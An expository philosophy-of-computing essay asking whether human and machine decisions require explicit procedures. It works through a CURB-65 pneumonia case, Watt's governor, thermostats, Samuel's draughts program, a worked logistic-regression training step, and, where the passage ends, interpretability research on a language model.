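# Whether human judgement is algorithmic and whether machine decisions need explicit procedures

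## What does it mean to decide with or without an explicit procedure?

Whether human judgement is algorithmic is a question in the philosophy of mind and the theory of computing. The question is whether a person who reaches a decision is working through a series of definite steps that a machine could also follow, even if the person does not know what they are. It is usually accompanied by the question of whether a computer can decide anything except by executing such steps. Many people see an obvious contrast. A nurse sees that a patient is getting worse and calls for help without consulting a rule, and even a thermostat switches the heating on with no rulebook inside it, whereas a computer does only what its program specifies. The contrast has practical importance in medicine because hospitals use clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians a recommendation or an estimate about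 a particular patient. When a recommendation turns out badly, people want to know who is responsible and whether anyone can find out how the machine produced it.

### One patient and four deciders

Suppose a 72-year-old woman comes into hospital with pneumonia. Her blood urea, which rises when the kidneys work poorly, is 8 mmol/L. She is breathing 32 times a minute, her blood pressure is 118/70, and she is not confused. The senior doctor on duty decides at a glance to admit her. The bedside monitor's alarm, set to go off at 30 breaths a minute, is already sounding. A junior doctor adds up her score on CURB-65, a five-item checklist for the severity of pneumonia. A learned model, a program whose numerical weights are set by training on data rather than by a programmer, outputs a probability that she will die within a month.

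CURB-65 is the easiest of the four to lay open, because all of it fits in a small table.

| Item | One point if | This patient | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion | Abbreviated Mental Test score of 8 or less, or new disorientation | Not confused | 0 |
| Urea | Over 7 mmol/L | 8 mmol/L | 1 |
| Respiratory rate | 30 breaths a minute or more | 32 | 1 |
| Blood pressure | Systolic below 90 mmHg, or diastolic 60 or less | 118/70 | 0 |
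| Age | 65 or more | 72 | 1 |

The sum is 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 3. A score of 3 to 5 means high risk, with a mortality above 15%. The cut-offs are those in NICE's *Pneumonia* (2025), a guideline from the body that advises the health service in England on treatment, and *Pneumonia severity scores in resource poor settings* lists the same ones. For scores of 3 or more, NICE advises clinicians to consider inpatient care, with referral to critical care if appropriate.

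So the woman gets a hospital bed whichever way the decision is made, at least if the model's probability is high and somebody acts on the alarm. But the agreement is a little fragile. With a urea of 7 she would have scored 2, and for that band (3% to 15% mortality) NICE lists hospital-run care at home alongside a bed on the ward. The senior doctor probably would not have changed her mind over one unit of urea. A family doctor would use the shorter CRB65 score, which leaves urea out. On that score she gets 2 points, still enough to consider sending her to hospital, but the corresponding mortality risk is only 1% to 10%. The two published procedures, both correctly applied, therefore put the same woman in different risk bands.

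### Algorithms and explicit procedures

An algorithm is a finite series of definite steps that yields a result and that someone or something can carry out without further judgement. The mathematician Alan Turing made this idea exact in 1936 by analysing how a human clerk calculates with pencil and paper. The clerk looks at a few symbols at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states of mind. The symbols and the current state together determine what the clerk writes, where the clerk looks next and which state follows. Turing described an abstract machine that works the same way and argued that it can compute whatever the clerk can.

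That analysis allows for algorithms outside computers, but it did not produce an agreed definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* shows that definitions still differ, and the differences sometimes matter in real cases. The logician Stephen Kleene and the computer scientist Donald Knuth both require an algorithm to halt. Yuri Gurevich, who gave a formal account of step-by-step algorithms, does not. A bedside monitor, for example, repeatedly checks the breathing rate until someone unplugs it. Each check ends in a result and would meet all three definitions, but the endless loop would meet only Gurevich's. People who disagree about whether the monitor "runs an algorithm" may therefore disagree partly about what the word means.

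Robin Hill's *What an Algorithm Is* (2016) offers a definition meant for people both inside and outside computer science. Hill defines an algorithm as a "finite, abstract, effective, compound control structure, imperatively given" that accomplishes "a given purpose under given provisions". "Abstract" means that the algorithm is general, so it covers any suitable patient and not just one. "Compound" means that it has several steps, and "imperatively given" means that the steps are commands. The provisions are whatever must be in place beforehand, which for CURB-65 would be an adult with pneumonia and a blood result.

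The key requirement is that each step be "effective", meaning that it calls for no insight or interpretation. Hill refuses to count ordinary recipes as algorithms because whoever follows one has to judge when enough is enough. By that standard CURB-65 is an algorithm, perhaps with a small reservation about who recognises "new disorientation". The NICE guideline that surrounds it is a recipe. NICE wants clinicians to use the score together with clinical judgement, warns that other illnesses or pregnancy can affect it, and uses the verb "consider" at the point of decision. The algorithm covers only the step from five findings to a score. People who speak of a hospital "admitting by CURB-65" conflate that score with the decision to admit, which no algorithm determines.

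An explicit procedure is an algorithm that someone has written down, in words or code, so that another person could follow it. Hill insists that an algorithm is distinct from both the text that expresses it and the process of running it. Saying that someone decided without an algorithm is therefore a much stronger claim than saying she decided without an explicit procedure, since the process in her head could consist of definite steps that nobody has written down.

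A procedure can be explicit even if it is long or was derived from data. *Pneumonia severity scores in resource poor settings* surveys scores that range from the easily memorable to the extremely complicated. One of them is a weighted sum of 20 variables that sorts patients into five risk categories. It would be tedious to calculate at the bedside, but anyone could do it. CURB-65 is much shorter, but it was derived from data. *Defining community acquired pneumonia severity on presentation to hospital* (2003), the study behind it, pooled three prospective studies from the UK, New Zealand and the Netherlands and used 80% of the data to derive its model. In that sense, CURB-65 was extracted from patient records with statistics, like the learned model on the ward. Unlike that model, it consists of five lines that a doctor can remember.

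The word "algorithm" is ambiguous when applied to learned models. FlowingData quotes the statistician Kristian Lum, who uses it for the instructions by which a computer learns from data, and calls the result a model. Programmers write the learning instructions but not the model's weights. It is much less clear that a file of weights is an explicit procedure for assessing pneumonia than that CURB-65 is one.

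### Following a rule and fitting one

Suppose someone went through the senior doctor's last two hundred pneumonia cases and found that she had admitted exactly the patients who scored 3 or more on CURB-65. Her behaviour would fit the rule, in the sense that what she does agrees with it, even if she had never heard of it. To follow the rule, she would also need a representation of it to guide what she does, as the table in the junior doctor's pocket guides her.

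We cannot tell from records of past decisions whether a doctor is following an explicit procedure, because any finite set of cases fits many rules, including some that differ from CURB-65 on the next patient. A better test is to change the rule and see whether the doctor's decisions change. If NICE raised the urea cut-off to 9, the 72-year-old woman would drop to 2 points, and the junior doctor, working from the new table, would classify her differently. The senior doctor's practice would not change unless she had read the announcement.

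A person can follow a rule in this sense without being aware of it. A doctor who learned the score as a student and no longer notices herself adding may still be following it, if her decisions result from what she learned. The senior doctor consults nothing and could not state a rule if asked. This shows that she is not reading from a procedure, but she may still be following a rule.

### Two senses of deciding

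Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, distinguished two senses of "decide". In the narrow sense, to decide is to select a course of action, whatever went on beforehand. Someone who picks a card for a conjuror has decided in this sense. In the broad sense, deciding includes the process of finding out what the options are, weighing them, and choosing on that basis.

Moor, a philosopher, introduced the distinction to answer the objection that computers make decisions only in the way a tossed coin does, and cannot investigate or evaluate anything. His counterexample was Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which looked a few moves ahead, scored each resulting position with a weighted sum of features of the board, and adjusted the weights by playing many games. The program surveyed options, evaluated them and chose one, which Moor called a paradigm of decision making.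 He thought the arithmetic was no objection, since a human player could use the same formula, only more slowly. Samuel pointed out that no known algorithm guaranteed a win or a draw, so his program had a procedure for choosing a move but could not guarantee that the move was right. Similarly, CURB-65 classifies a patient's risk without establishing whether she will live.

The ward alarm decides at most in the narrow sense. It has two states, and a breathing rate of 30 puts it in one of them without any comparison of alternatives. The learned model may not decide even in that sense, because a probability of 0.2 doesn't select anything. The software picks one course over another only when the hospital attaches a cut-off, such as "flag everyone above 0.15". Similarly, CURB-65 on paper doesn't select anything until somebody adds up the score.

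The senior doctor took only one look, but we cannot tell from that whether she decided only in the narrow sense, with no weighing, or weighed the case too quickly to notice. Moor argues that awareness of deciding varies too much to be essential to a decision. He gives the example of drivers who make complex decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else, and he counts these as decisions in the broad sense too.

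Moor also distinguished the ability to make decisions from the power to make them, which requires authority. A model that assesses pneumonia better than any doctor has no power to admit patients until a hospital grants it.

### Three theses and two inferences

With these terms in hand, the contrast between people and computers breaks up into parts that can be true or false separately. Three of them are theses about what can decide:

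- People can decide without an explicit procedure.
- Simple mechanisms, such as a thermostat or a bedside alarm, can decide without one.
- Computers cannot.

Two practical arguments start from the theses. The first is that if a computer only executes a procedure, the people who wrote the procedure or chose to use it are responsible for the result, whereas a doctor who decides without one is responsible for the decision herself. The second is that if a computer reached its result through a procedure, an investigator can retrace the steps to find out how, whereas a doctor can offer only her own account of how she decided.

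This set of five is assembled from several authors. According to Moor, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus went well beyond the thesis about people and held that all intelligent behaviour involves capacities that no one can program. H. Thompson calls the thermostat an automatic decision-making system that people empowered long ago. The thesis about computers draws on the ordinary picture of programming in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which an algorithm expresses the procedure, a program implements it and a machine executes the program.

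John Snapper, a philosopher who wrote about responsibility for computer errors in 1985 and returned to the subject in a chapter on health care, distinguished people from computers by their attitudes towards their choices rather than by whether they follow explicit procedures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, he argued that computers are capable of deliberate choice but lack the appropriate attitude towards their choices, such as regret. He therefore did not regard those choices as voluntary. Sesnovich (1986), in *Computer Ethics*, a review of the journal issue that carried the 1985 article, adds that Snapper used Aristotle's ethics to analyse what "decision" means in the case of a computer. The publisher's summary of Snapper (1997), *Responsibility for computer-based decisions in health care*, presents the computer as an agent that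 people can deem responsible for certain kinds of errors.

Part of the package's appeal comes from using "procedure" in two senses. The senior doctor is said to decide without a procedure because she consulted no text, while the computer is said to decide with one because definite steps went on inside it. Each is judged by the standard that supports the contrast between them. If the standard is whether anyone has written down how the task is done, the learned model may turn out to resemble the doctor. If it is whether definite steps take place inside, the doctor's brain needs to be examined as much as the machine does, and it is irrelevant that she looked nothing up.

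The inferences also have gaps. The junior doctor who added up 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 followed an explicit procedure as strictly as any computer could. Yet NICE states that its guideline is not mandatory and does not override the professional's responsibility for the decision. Following somebody else's procedure is therefore not enough to shift responsibility to whoever wrote it, so the inference needs some further difference between the doctor and the machine. According to a post on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association (2023), the difference is that a human decision-maker's reasoning can be challenged and the person can be held to account for a mistake, while blaming a computer is useless. That may well be right, but this difference concerns who can answer a challenge, and it would remain even if the doctor had worked from a checklist throughout.

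Applied to review, the inference assumes that a person can learn something from the steps a machine has executed. This is true of CURB-65, because the whole record is one line of addition and a reviewer who suspects an error can check the urea. The same post on the Blog of the APA describes the opposite case, in which machine learning produces outputs through mathematics so complicated that even specialists cannot explain them. Such a system also executes definite steps, but a complete list of them could still leave the reviewer with no idea why this woman got a high number.

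## Can a simple mechanism decide without a procedure?

The thesis that simple mechanisms can decide without a procedure combines the claims that they decide and that they have no procedure. It is hard to find a device for which both are clearly true, although both seem obvious for a thermostat. James Watt's governor for steam engines is the best example of a mechanism without a procedure, but it is a rather poor example of one that decides anything.

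### A coin and a thermostat

Suppose two antibiotics would suit the woman with pneumonia equally well, and her doctor tosses a coin to choose between them. The coin turns a flick of the thumb into heads or tails, but nothing in it represents a rule. The rule "heads means the first drug" exists only in the doctor's head, and without that rule, the result wouldn't select a drug. The toss produces a decision in Moor's narrow sense, the bare selection of an option, but it is really the doctor who decides, using the coin.

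A traditional thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand at different rates. The strip bends as the room warms or cools until it opens or closes the heating circuit. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) describes a simple version that switches the heat off a degree above the set temperature, switches it on a degree below, and otherwise leaves it as it is. If the dial is set to 20 degrees, the heating in a room at exactly 20 may be on or off, depending on whether the room last reached 19 or 21.

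The thermostat does contain something like a representation, because the position of the dial stands for a temperature. If someone turns it down to 17, the heating will stay off in a room that has cooled from 19 to 18, whereas before it would have come on. Similarly, the junior doctor classifies patients differently once NICE changes a cut-off. But the dial represents only the number in the rule. The thermostat fits the rule without following it, because the rest of the rule ("heat the room if it is colder than this") is built into the arrangement of the strip and the contacts, and changing it would mean physically altering the device.

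This is true only of older thermostats. A digital thermostat does the same job, but it has a small processor that runs a program, which is an explicit procedure. As with the senior doctor, behaviour alone is a poor guide to whether a procedure is being followed.

### Watt's governor

In his 1995 paper *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?*, the philosopher Tim van Gelder chose a purer case, Watt's centrifugal governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed when the load or steam pressure changes. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each with a weight at the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing up and out, and a linkage partly closes the throttle valve. Less steam reaches the engine, so it slows down. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

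Van Gelder contrasted this with the way a computer might do the job. A computational governor would run an algorithm along these lines:

1. Measure the speed of the engine's flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If the two agree, return to step 1. If they differ, measure the steam pressure, calculate the change in pressure needed, and calculate the valve adjustment that would bring it about.
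4. Adjust the valve and return to step 1.

Each step produces or uses a symbol for something, such as the speed or the size of the error. Watt's device contains no such symbols. To describe it, van Gelder used an equation for the angle θ between the arms and the vertical:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r (dθ/dt)

The left side is the acceleration of the angle. On the right, ω is the speed of the engine and n is a constant that converts it into the speed of the spindle. The first term is the outward effect of the spinning. The second is the pull of gravity, where g is the gravitational acceleration and l is the length of the arms. The third is friction at the hinges, where r is a constant. Without friction, the arms would keep swinging indefinitely.

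Raised arms come to rest at the angle where cos θ = g / (l(nω)²), found by setting the angle's velocity and acceleration to zero. With arms half a metre long, the angle is about 38 degrees when the spindle turns at 5 radians a second (about 48 turns a minute) and about 50 degrees at 5.5 radians a second. A 10% increase in speed therefore moves the arms a long way, which makes them useful for working a valve.

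The equation treats the engine's speed as fixed, as if the arms were disconnected from the throttle. In the working engine, the speed depends on the throttle, and the throttle depends on the angle of the arms. Van Gelder added a second equation, in schematic form only, for how the speed changes with the throttle setting. Each equation contains a quantity that the other governs, because the arms and the engine's speed affect each other at the same time.

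Van Gelder's denial that the governor computes depends heavily on this mutual influence. He was arguing against a conception of computing as the rule-governed manipulation of symbolic representations. According to the blogger Murphy (2015), his central inference is that the governor cannot be computational because it has no representations. An obvious objection is that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. Van Gelder answered that representation is too simple a relation to describe their interaction, since each continuously affects the other. The angle corresponds neatly to the speed only once the system has settled.

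Van Gelder also had a reason that concerns steps rather than symbols. The computational governor measures, then compares, then adjusts. Watt's governor does all of this continuously and at the same time, so any division of its motion into separate operations is arbitrary. According to Tonneau, van Gelder used the example to suggest that cognition is more like a dynamical system without representations than like a digital computer.

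The argument about representation seems to me the weaker of the two, if one may put it that way of a dispute that continues.

William Bechtel, a philosopher of science, replied in 1998 that the angle does represent the speed, because the valve responds to the angle and the arrangement works only because the angle varies with the speed. An imperfect match between angle and speed doesn't rule this out, since a thermometer registers a patient's temperature even though it lags behind it. But to follow a rule, the governor would have to represent a rule for responding to the speed, and even if Bechtel is right, it represents only the speed itself.

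In *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, Isaac argues that intuitions about simple systems like the governor have had too much influence, and he proposes analog computers as a better comparison, particularly the MONIAC, which calculates with flowing water. Analog computers work with continuous quantities, so a device that operates smoothly may still compute. But smooth operation is evidence that the governor doesn't run an algorithm, because an algorithm consists of definite steps. A programmer could simulate the governor by advancing the equation a thousandth of a second at a time, but those steps would be part of the simulation, not the engine.

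### Beliefs, goals and alternatives

McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought we could legitimately ascribe beliefs to a thermostat. On his account, it can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and its goal is that the room should be OK. Each belief corresponds to a state of the device, arises from something like observation, and leads to action that suits the goal. McCarthy preferred the most economical set of beliefs that accounts for a system's behaviour, so he ascribed none to a stone, which doesn't do anything.

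McCarthy admitted that nobody needs the beliefs he ascribed to a thermostat to understand how it works, and that he defended them "partly as a provocation". Such beliefs are more useful when we know less about the mechanism. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water. Neither thermostat was mistaken, and the fault was a stuck valve. Thinking about what the thermostats believed had given him a short list of faults to check.

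The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a similar approach, which he called the intentional stance. It means predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The philosopher John Searle, a critic of such claims about computers, found the idea comic. In a passage in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and presents the answer as a favourite example of exaggeration.

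McCarthy's account shows little about deciding. He wrote that the thermostat does no reasoning, and that the internal structure of a sentence like "The room is too cold" belongs to our language, not to the device. So ascribing that belief to the thermostat gives no reason to think it represents a rule. Like the ward alarm, it only compares a reading with a setting, and doesn't weigh heating the room against leaving it cold.

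McCarthy suggests calling an output a deliberate action if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. This test separates the thermostat from the coin, because changing the thermostat's target can change what it does, whereas a coin has no target to change. That makes "the thermostat decided to switch on" easier to justify than "the coin decided on the first drug". But a system can pass the test even if it has only one response available for each combination of target and circumstances, and the output of such a system is a decision in the narrow sense at most.

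The governor may not decide even in the sense that a thermostat does. A thermostat has two outputs and switches between them at a definite moment. The governor's valve moves smoothly through a range of positions and never selects one option over another. If continuous adjustment is enough for deciding, then a float in a cistern decides how much water to let in, and the word "decide" becomes much less useful.

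### Does every object run a procedure?

A more radical objection is that every physical object has a procedure. Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Searle argued for a similar conclusion in 1990, in less detail. If they were right, a rock would implement every such automaton, and the contrast between computers and simple mechanisms would disappear.

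Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains the argument by comparing a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 with an automaton that alternates between states A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because outside influences keep altering it slightly, so we can name its state in each minute separately, from s1 to s7. If we define A as "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B as "s2, s4 or s6", the rock passes through ABABABA, just as the automaton does. The same trick works for any other sequence.

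Chalmers replies that going through a sequence of states is not enough to implement an automaton. Each state must reliably cause the next, for every transition in the automaton's table, including those that never occur on a particular run. The rock fails because a slightly different draught at 12:03 could have put it into a state not on the list.

Chalmers then strengthens the objection by granting that a rock with a reliable clock and a dial attached would meet the requirement for any automaton that takes no input. He concludes that such automata are too trivial to describe a mind, since their states follow one another in unbranching sequences. Once there are inputs, the system must respond correctly to each possible input in each state, and the rock with its clock does not.

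Even then, a system with a dial and a complete record of its inputs will implement any automaton that has the same input and output behaviour. Chalmers rules this out by requiring the internal states to have separate parts that interact in the right way. For example, one device for scoring CURB-65 could store the score for each of the 32 combinations of the five findings, and another could add the points one at a time. Their outputs would be identical, but only the second would have a running total that each finding can change.

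Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker claim than Putnam's: over a limited period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton, which is the sequence of states it passes through on one particular run. Chalmers had already granted that Putnam's construction reproduces a trace. Whether a trace could be enough for a mind is disputed, but it is not enough for control. A timer might click on and off at exactly the moments a thermostat did yesterday, but unlike the thermostat, it would have kept the same pattern if somebody had opened a window.

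The real thermostat would have responded to the window, and this has an awkward consequence for the second thesis. With the dial at 20, its whole behaviour fits in a table:

| Room temperature | If the heating is off | If the heating is on |
|---|---|---|
| 19 or below | Switches on | Stays on |
| Between 19 and 21 | Stays off | Stays on |
| 21 or above | Stays off | Switches off |

A working thermostat can reliably make all six transitions, even if only some of them occur on a given day. By Chalmers's standard for automata with inputs, it therefore implements this automaton. It has a procedure in the sense that definite steps take place inside it, but not in the sense that it represents and follows a rule. The governor is a better example of a device without steps, but the thermostat seemed to make decisions because it switches cleanly between two states.

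The thesis is right only that a mechanism can select an option without following a rule. This refutes the view that orderly behaviour requires internal rules, but it gives little support to the claim that people can decide without them. When the senior doctor admits her patient at a glance, her colleagues assume that she has considered the alternatives. A thermostat has no alternatives to consider, so it cannot show that anyone could consider them without a procedure.

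## Do computers need an explicit procedure?

A computer does only what its program calls for, but this doesn't show that it needs an explicit procedure to make a decision, though people who hold that view usually think it does. The program's instructions may all be about multiplying and adding numbers, while the rule that separates patients who need a bed from those who don't appears in none of them.

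### The machine does what we order

Ada Lovelace gave the classic statement of the view in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". If she was right, anyone who programs a computer to assess pneumonia must first know how to assess pneumonia well enough to write down the steps.

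In the *Fortune* article *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, Burck (1964) applied the same idea to judgement. He quoted researchers who had noticed that people who recognise a pattern often don't know how they do it, because the basis is too complex to specify. Burck commented that anyone who wants a machine to do the same must specify the basis anyway, since a computer works from a set of instructions. This is almost exactly the contrast between the senior doctor and the software on her ward.

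Alan Fraser, of Cardiff University's School of Medicine, restated the view for clinicians in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026). He opens with Lovelace's remark and objects to the way people talk about medical software. An expert group advising the European Commission had defined AI systems as reasoning about data and deciding on the best action. Fraser replies that software does neither "in a human sense" and only produces responses to instructions. He coins the word "logimorphism" for attributing human qualities to software, and he worries that doctors who talk this way will become less critical of the software's output.

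Fraser makes two claims here that should be kept separate, because software might lack everything distinctive about human decisions, such as awareness or understanding, and still classify patients by a rule that nobody wrote. Only his claim about instructions bears on the third thesis, and he doesn't say what the instructions are for.

In one of Fraser's own examples, researchers trained a neural network, a learned model made of many simple connected units, to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoid eating refried beans, and it did so with moderate accuracy. Fraser takes this as evidence that the model has no real understanding, and he is probably right. But no radiologist knows how to tell from a knee X-ray whether a patient avoids refried beans, so nobody could have ordered the machine to do it in Lovelace's sense, and the researchers knew only how to order it to look for patterns.

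### Turing's reply

In response to Lovelace's objection, Turing (1950) thought that the evidence available to her gave her no reason to credit the Analytical Engine with originality, but did not prove that it had none. The engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other machine that works in discrete steps, including one that learns, if such a machine is possible.

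Turing also considered a version of the objection in which a machine can never take us by surprise. He answered that machines often surprised him, mainly because he calculated in a hurry and took risks. He thought the objection depended on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

Even so, surprise is weak evidence against Lovelace. A junior doctor who adds carelessly may be surprised by a CURB-65 total, even though CURB-65 is a fully explicit procedure. Fraser's summary of Turing mentions only this part of his reply, that we can order a computer to be original by programming it to give answers we cannot predict. Turing makes a better argument later in his paper, where he discusses learning.

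Turing proposed writing a program for something like a child's mind and then educating it. He estimated that writing an adult mind directly might take sixty people fifty years, if each matched his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day. In a simple version of the child machine, a punishment signal makes whatever the machine has just done less likely to recur, and a reward makes it more likely. Turing had built one and taught it a few things, though he considered his teaching methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

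Turing observed that the teacher of a machine that learns will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Someone who programs an ordinary calculation, by contrast, tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing thought Lovelace's dictum looked strange once machines were taught this way.

He then asked how learning could change a machine's rules, since those rules are supposed to describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it. He answered that those rules stay fixed, and that learning changes only less ambitious rules, which are meant to hold only temporarily. He compared the arrangement to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because it stays in force while Congress passes and repeals ordinary laws under it. A programmer has to write the rules for learning, but not the temporary rules that the machine uses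 for its task.

### Samuel's draughts program

Moor's example of a computer that decides in the broad sense is Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which had rules of both kinds. Samuel (1959) reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of play to beat its programmer.

The program scored the positions a few moves ahead, then worked backwards, assuming that its opponent would always choose the reply worst for the program. In one version, Samuel fixed the scoring formula himself, so the program had an explicit procedure for judging a position. The formula had four terms, the most important being the advantage in pieces, and he chose it by testing several formulas against games from books.

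In another version, the program adjusted the formula. Samuel supplied a list of 38 possible terms, and the program used 16 at a time, all with equal weights at the start. Learning worked roughly like this:

1. The program stored the score it had given to a position.
2. After the next moves, it looked ahead again and compared the new score with the old one.
3. If the new score was higher, the old one had probably been too low. Terms that had raised the old score then tended to gain weight, and terms that had lowered it tended to lose weight.
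4. A term that repeatedly showed the weakest connection with these errors went to the bottom of the reserve list, and another term replaced it.

The program practised by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Only Alpha adjusted its formula during a game. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's formula. If Alpha lost three times, the program set the largest weight in Alpha's formula to zero, in case Alpha had got stuck with a formula that small changes could not improve.

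By game 28, the program was using a formula that no programmer had written. It had replaced 29 terms, and at least 20 different terms had held the largest weight at some point. Two of them lost first place and later regained it with the opposite sign, so a feature that had counted in favour of a position now counted against it. Its play improved from extremely poor to better than average, although it still couldn't win with two kings against one in a double corner.

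Samuel did write the list of terms and the method of adjusting them. He also calculated the piece advantage separately and did not let the program alter it, because it was part of the definition of the task. If its sign had been reversed, the program would have become better at losing. Burck's view was also partly right, because the program could learn how much a feature mattered only if Samuel could specify that feature, and he could not define some of the concepts that expert players seemed to use.

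The program was weaker than its reputation, according to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. Moor reports that it beat a champion, but in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* Samuel conceded that even a much improved version could not outplay masters. This matters little for the third thesis, because nobody wrote the program's rule, however mediocre it was.

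Samuel himself agreed with Lovelace. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that automatic programming leaves designers without an effective understanding of many of the stages by which a machine reaches its conclusions. Four months later, Samuel wrote in *Science* that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", according to Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He also wrote that a machine's apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

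These views are compatible, since Wiener wrote about what designers understand and Samuel about where a machine's behaviour comes from. But Samuel uses "put in" too broadly. The final weights followed from his instructions and the games the program played. If that means he put them in, then Euclid put in every theorem that follows from his axioms, including the ones he never thought of. Someone can supply everything that determines a rule without knowing the rule, and Lovelace's remark was about what we know how to order a machine to do.

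### One training step

A logistic unit is a much smaller example of the same thing. It multiplies each finding by a weight, adds the results to a starting number called the bias, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a hospital uses one to estimate the probability that a patient with pneumonia will die within a month. The bias is −3, and the weights are 1.1 for being 65 or over, 0.8 for raised urea and 1.4 for fast breathing. These numbers are invented for illustration.

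Each finding counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. The 72-year-old woman has all three, so the sum is:

−3 + 1.1 + 0.8 + 1.4 = 0.3

The unit converts this into a probability:

1 / (1 + e^(−0.3)) ≈ 0.57

Now suppose that she survives and her record becomes a training example. The correct answer is 0, so the error is about 0.57. The programmer has written one line for learning from errors:

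new weight = old weight − learning rate × error × input

With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight of each finding she has falls by 0.5 × 0.57, or about 0.29. The bias falls by the same amount, because the program treats it as the weight of an input that is always 1.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | −3.00 | −3.29 |
| Weight for age 65 or over | 1.10 | 0.81 |
| Weight for raised urea | 0.80 | 0.51 |
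| Weight for fast breathing | 1.40 | 1.11 |
| Output for this woman | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Output for a similar woman with normal urea | 0.38 | 0.20 |

If the hospital flags everyone above 0.5, the unit would have flagged this woman before the step but not after it. After the step, it would also give a lower estimate for the similar woman, who was not in the training data. Fast breathing counted for 1.75 times as much as raised urea before the step and now counts for more than twice as much, which amounts to a claim about pneumonia that no doctor or programmer made.

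One survivor is poor evidence for such a claim, because even if 0.57 was exactly right, 43 out of 100 such patients would survive. Real training therefore uses many patients and usually much smaller steps, so that no single case has much influence. In both this example and real training, the programmer chooses the findings, the learning rate and the line of code that corrects errors, and the computer executes that line exactly. The line doesn't mention urea or breathing, so a bank could use it unchanged to learn which customers will default on their loans.

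The new rule is still easy to read. A doctor could copy the "After" column onto a card and work out the next patient's risk with a pocket calculator, and the card would be an explicit procedure. Learned rules become harder to read as they grow.

### From four numbers to a language model

EfficientNet-B7, an image-recognition network that Fraser mentions, has 66 million adjustable numbers, compared with four in the logistic unit. Large language models can have many more. They train on enormous amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

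People write much of such a system. They design the architecture, which determines how the layers of arithmetic fit together. They choose the training objective, which in its basic form is to give a high probability to the token that came next in the text. They also write the procedures for adjusting the weights and for choosing tokens when the finished model produces an answer. The weights themselves come from training. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) contrast the simple training algorithms that people design with the complicated mechanisms that result. These mechanisms include internal features that nobody had to define in advance. Samuel got stuck on the problem of obtaining features this way.

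People can also give a language model instructions in ordinary English. Turing expected something like this. He thought teaching by rewards and punishments would be painfully slow, and wanted the machine to learn to obey orders in a symbolic language. A hospital could paste the whole CURB-65 table into its instructions to a model. There would then be an explicit procedure for the task, but the model might not follow it, just as a junior doctor who carries the table might not use it.

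Sampling adds chance. The model gives each possible next token a score, and a setting called the temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the highest scores. Suppose the candidates are "admit", "observe" and "discharge", with invented scores of 2, 1 and 0. The program divides each score by the temperature T, raises e to the result, and scales the three numbers so they add up to 1. At T = 1, "admit" has a probability of 67%. At T = 0.5 this rises to 87%, and at T = 2 it falls to 51%, with "discharge" at 19%. The model can therefore give different recommendations for the same patient on different runs, even with the same weights.

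A computer that picks tokens at random is still following instructions. "Draw a random number and pick the corresponding token" is a definite step that requires no judgement. It resembles the doctor's coin toss between antibiotics, except that the model's weights set the odds. Chance also does little to answer Lovelace's objection. McCarthy and his colleagues suggested in 1955, in a passage Fraser quotes, that creative thinking differs from unimaginative competence by "the injection of some randomness", but they added that intuition had to guide it. In a language model, the learned weights provide the guidance, so they are a better place than the randomness to look for something that nobody ordered.

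Turing recommended randomness for another purpose, to search for good behaviour during learning. His example was to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. This example favours counting over guessing, because the only answer is 81. Someone who counts upwards from 51 gets there on the 31st attempt, while someone who guesses at random, without keeping track, needs 149 attempts on average. Turing argued that guessing works better when there are many acceptable answers, as he expected there to be in learning. If so, a programmer who leaves part of the search to chance may not know which of the acceptable rules the machine will end up with.

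### How a language model adds

Researchers can look for the rule that a trained model actually uses. Lindsey and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024. They built a replacement model that approximately reproduces the original's internal activity using 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They then traced which features influenced which others as the model produced an answer. Because the replacement is imperfect, they tested their explanations by suppressing or swapping features in the original model and checking whether its output changed as predicted.

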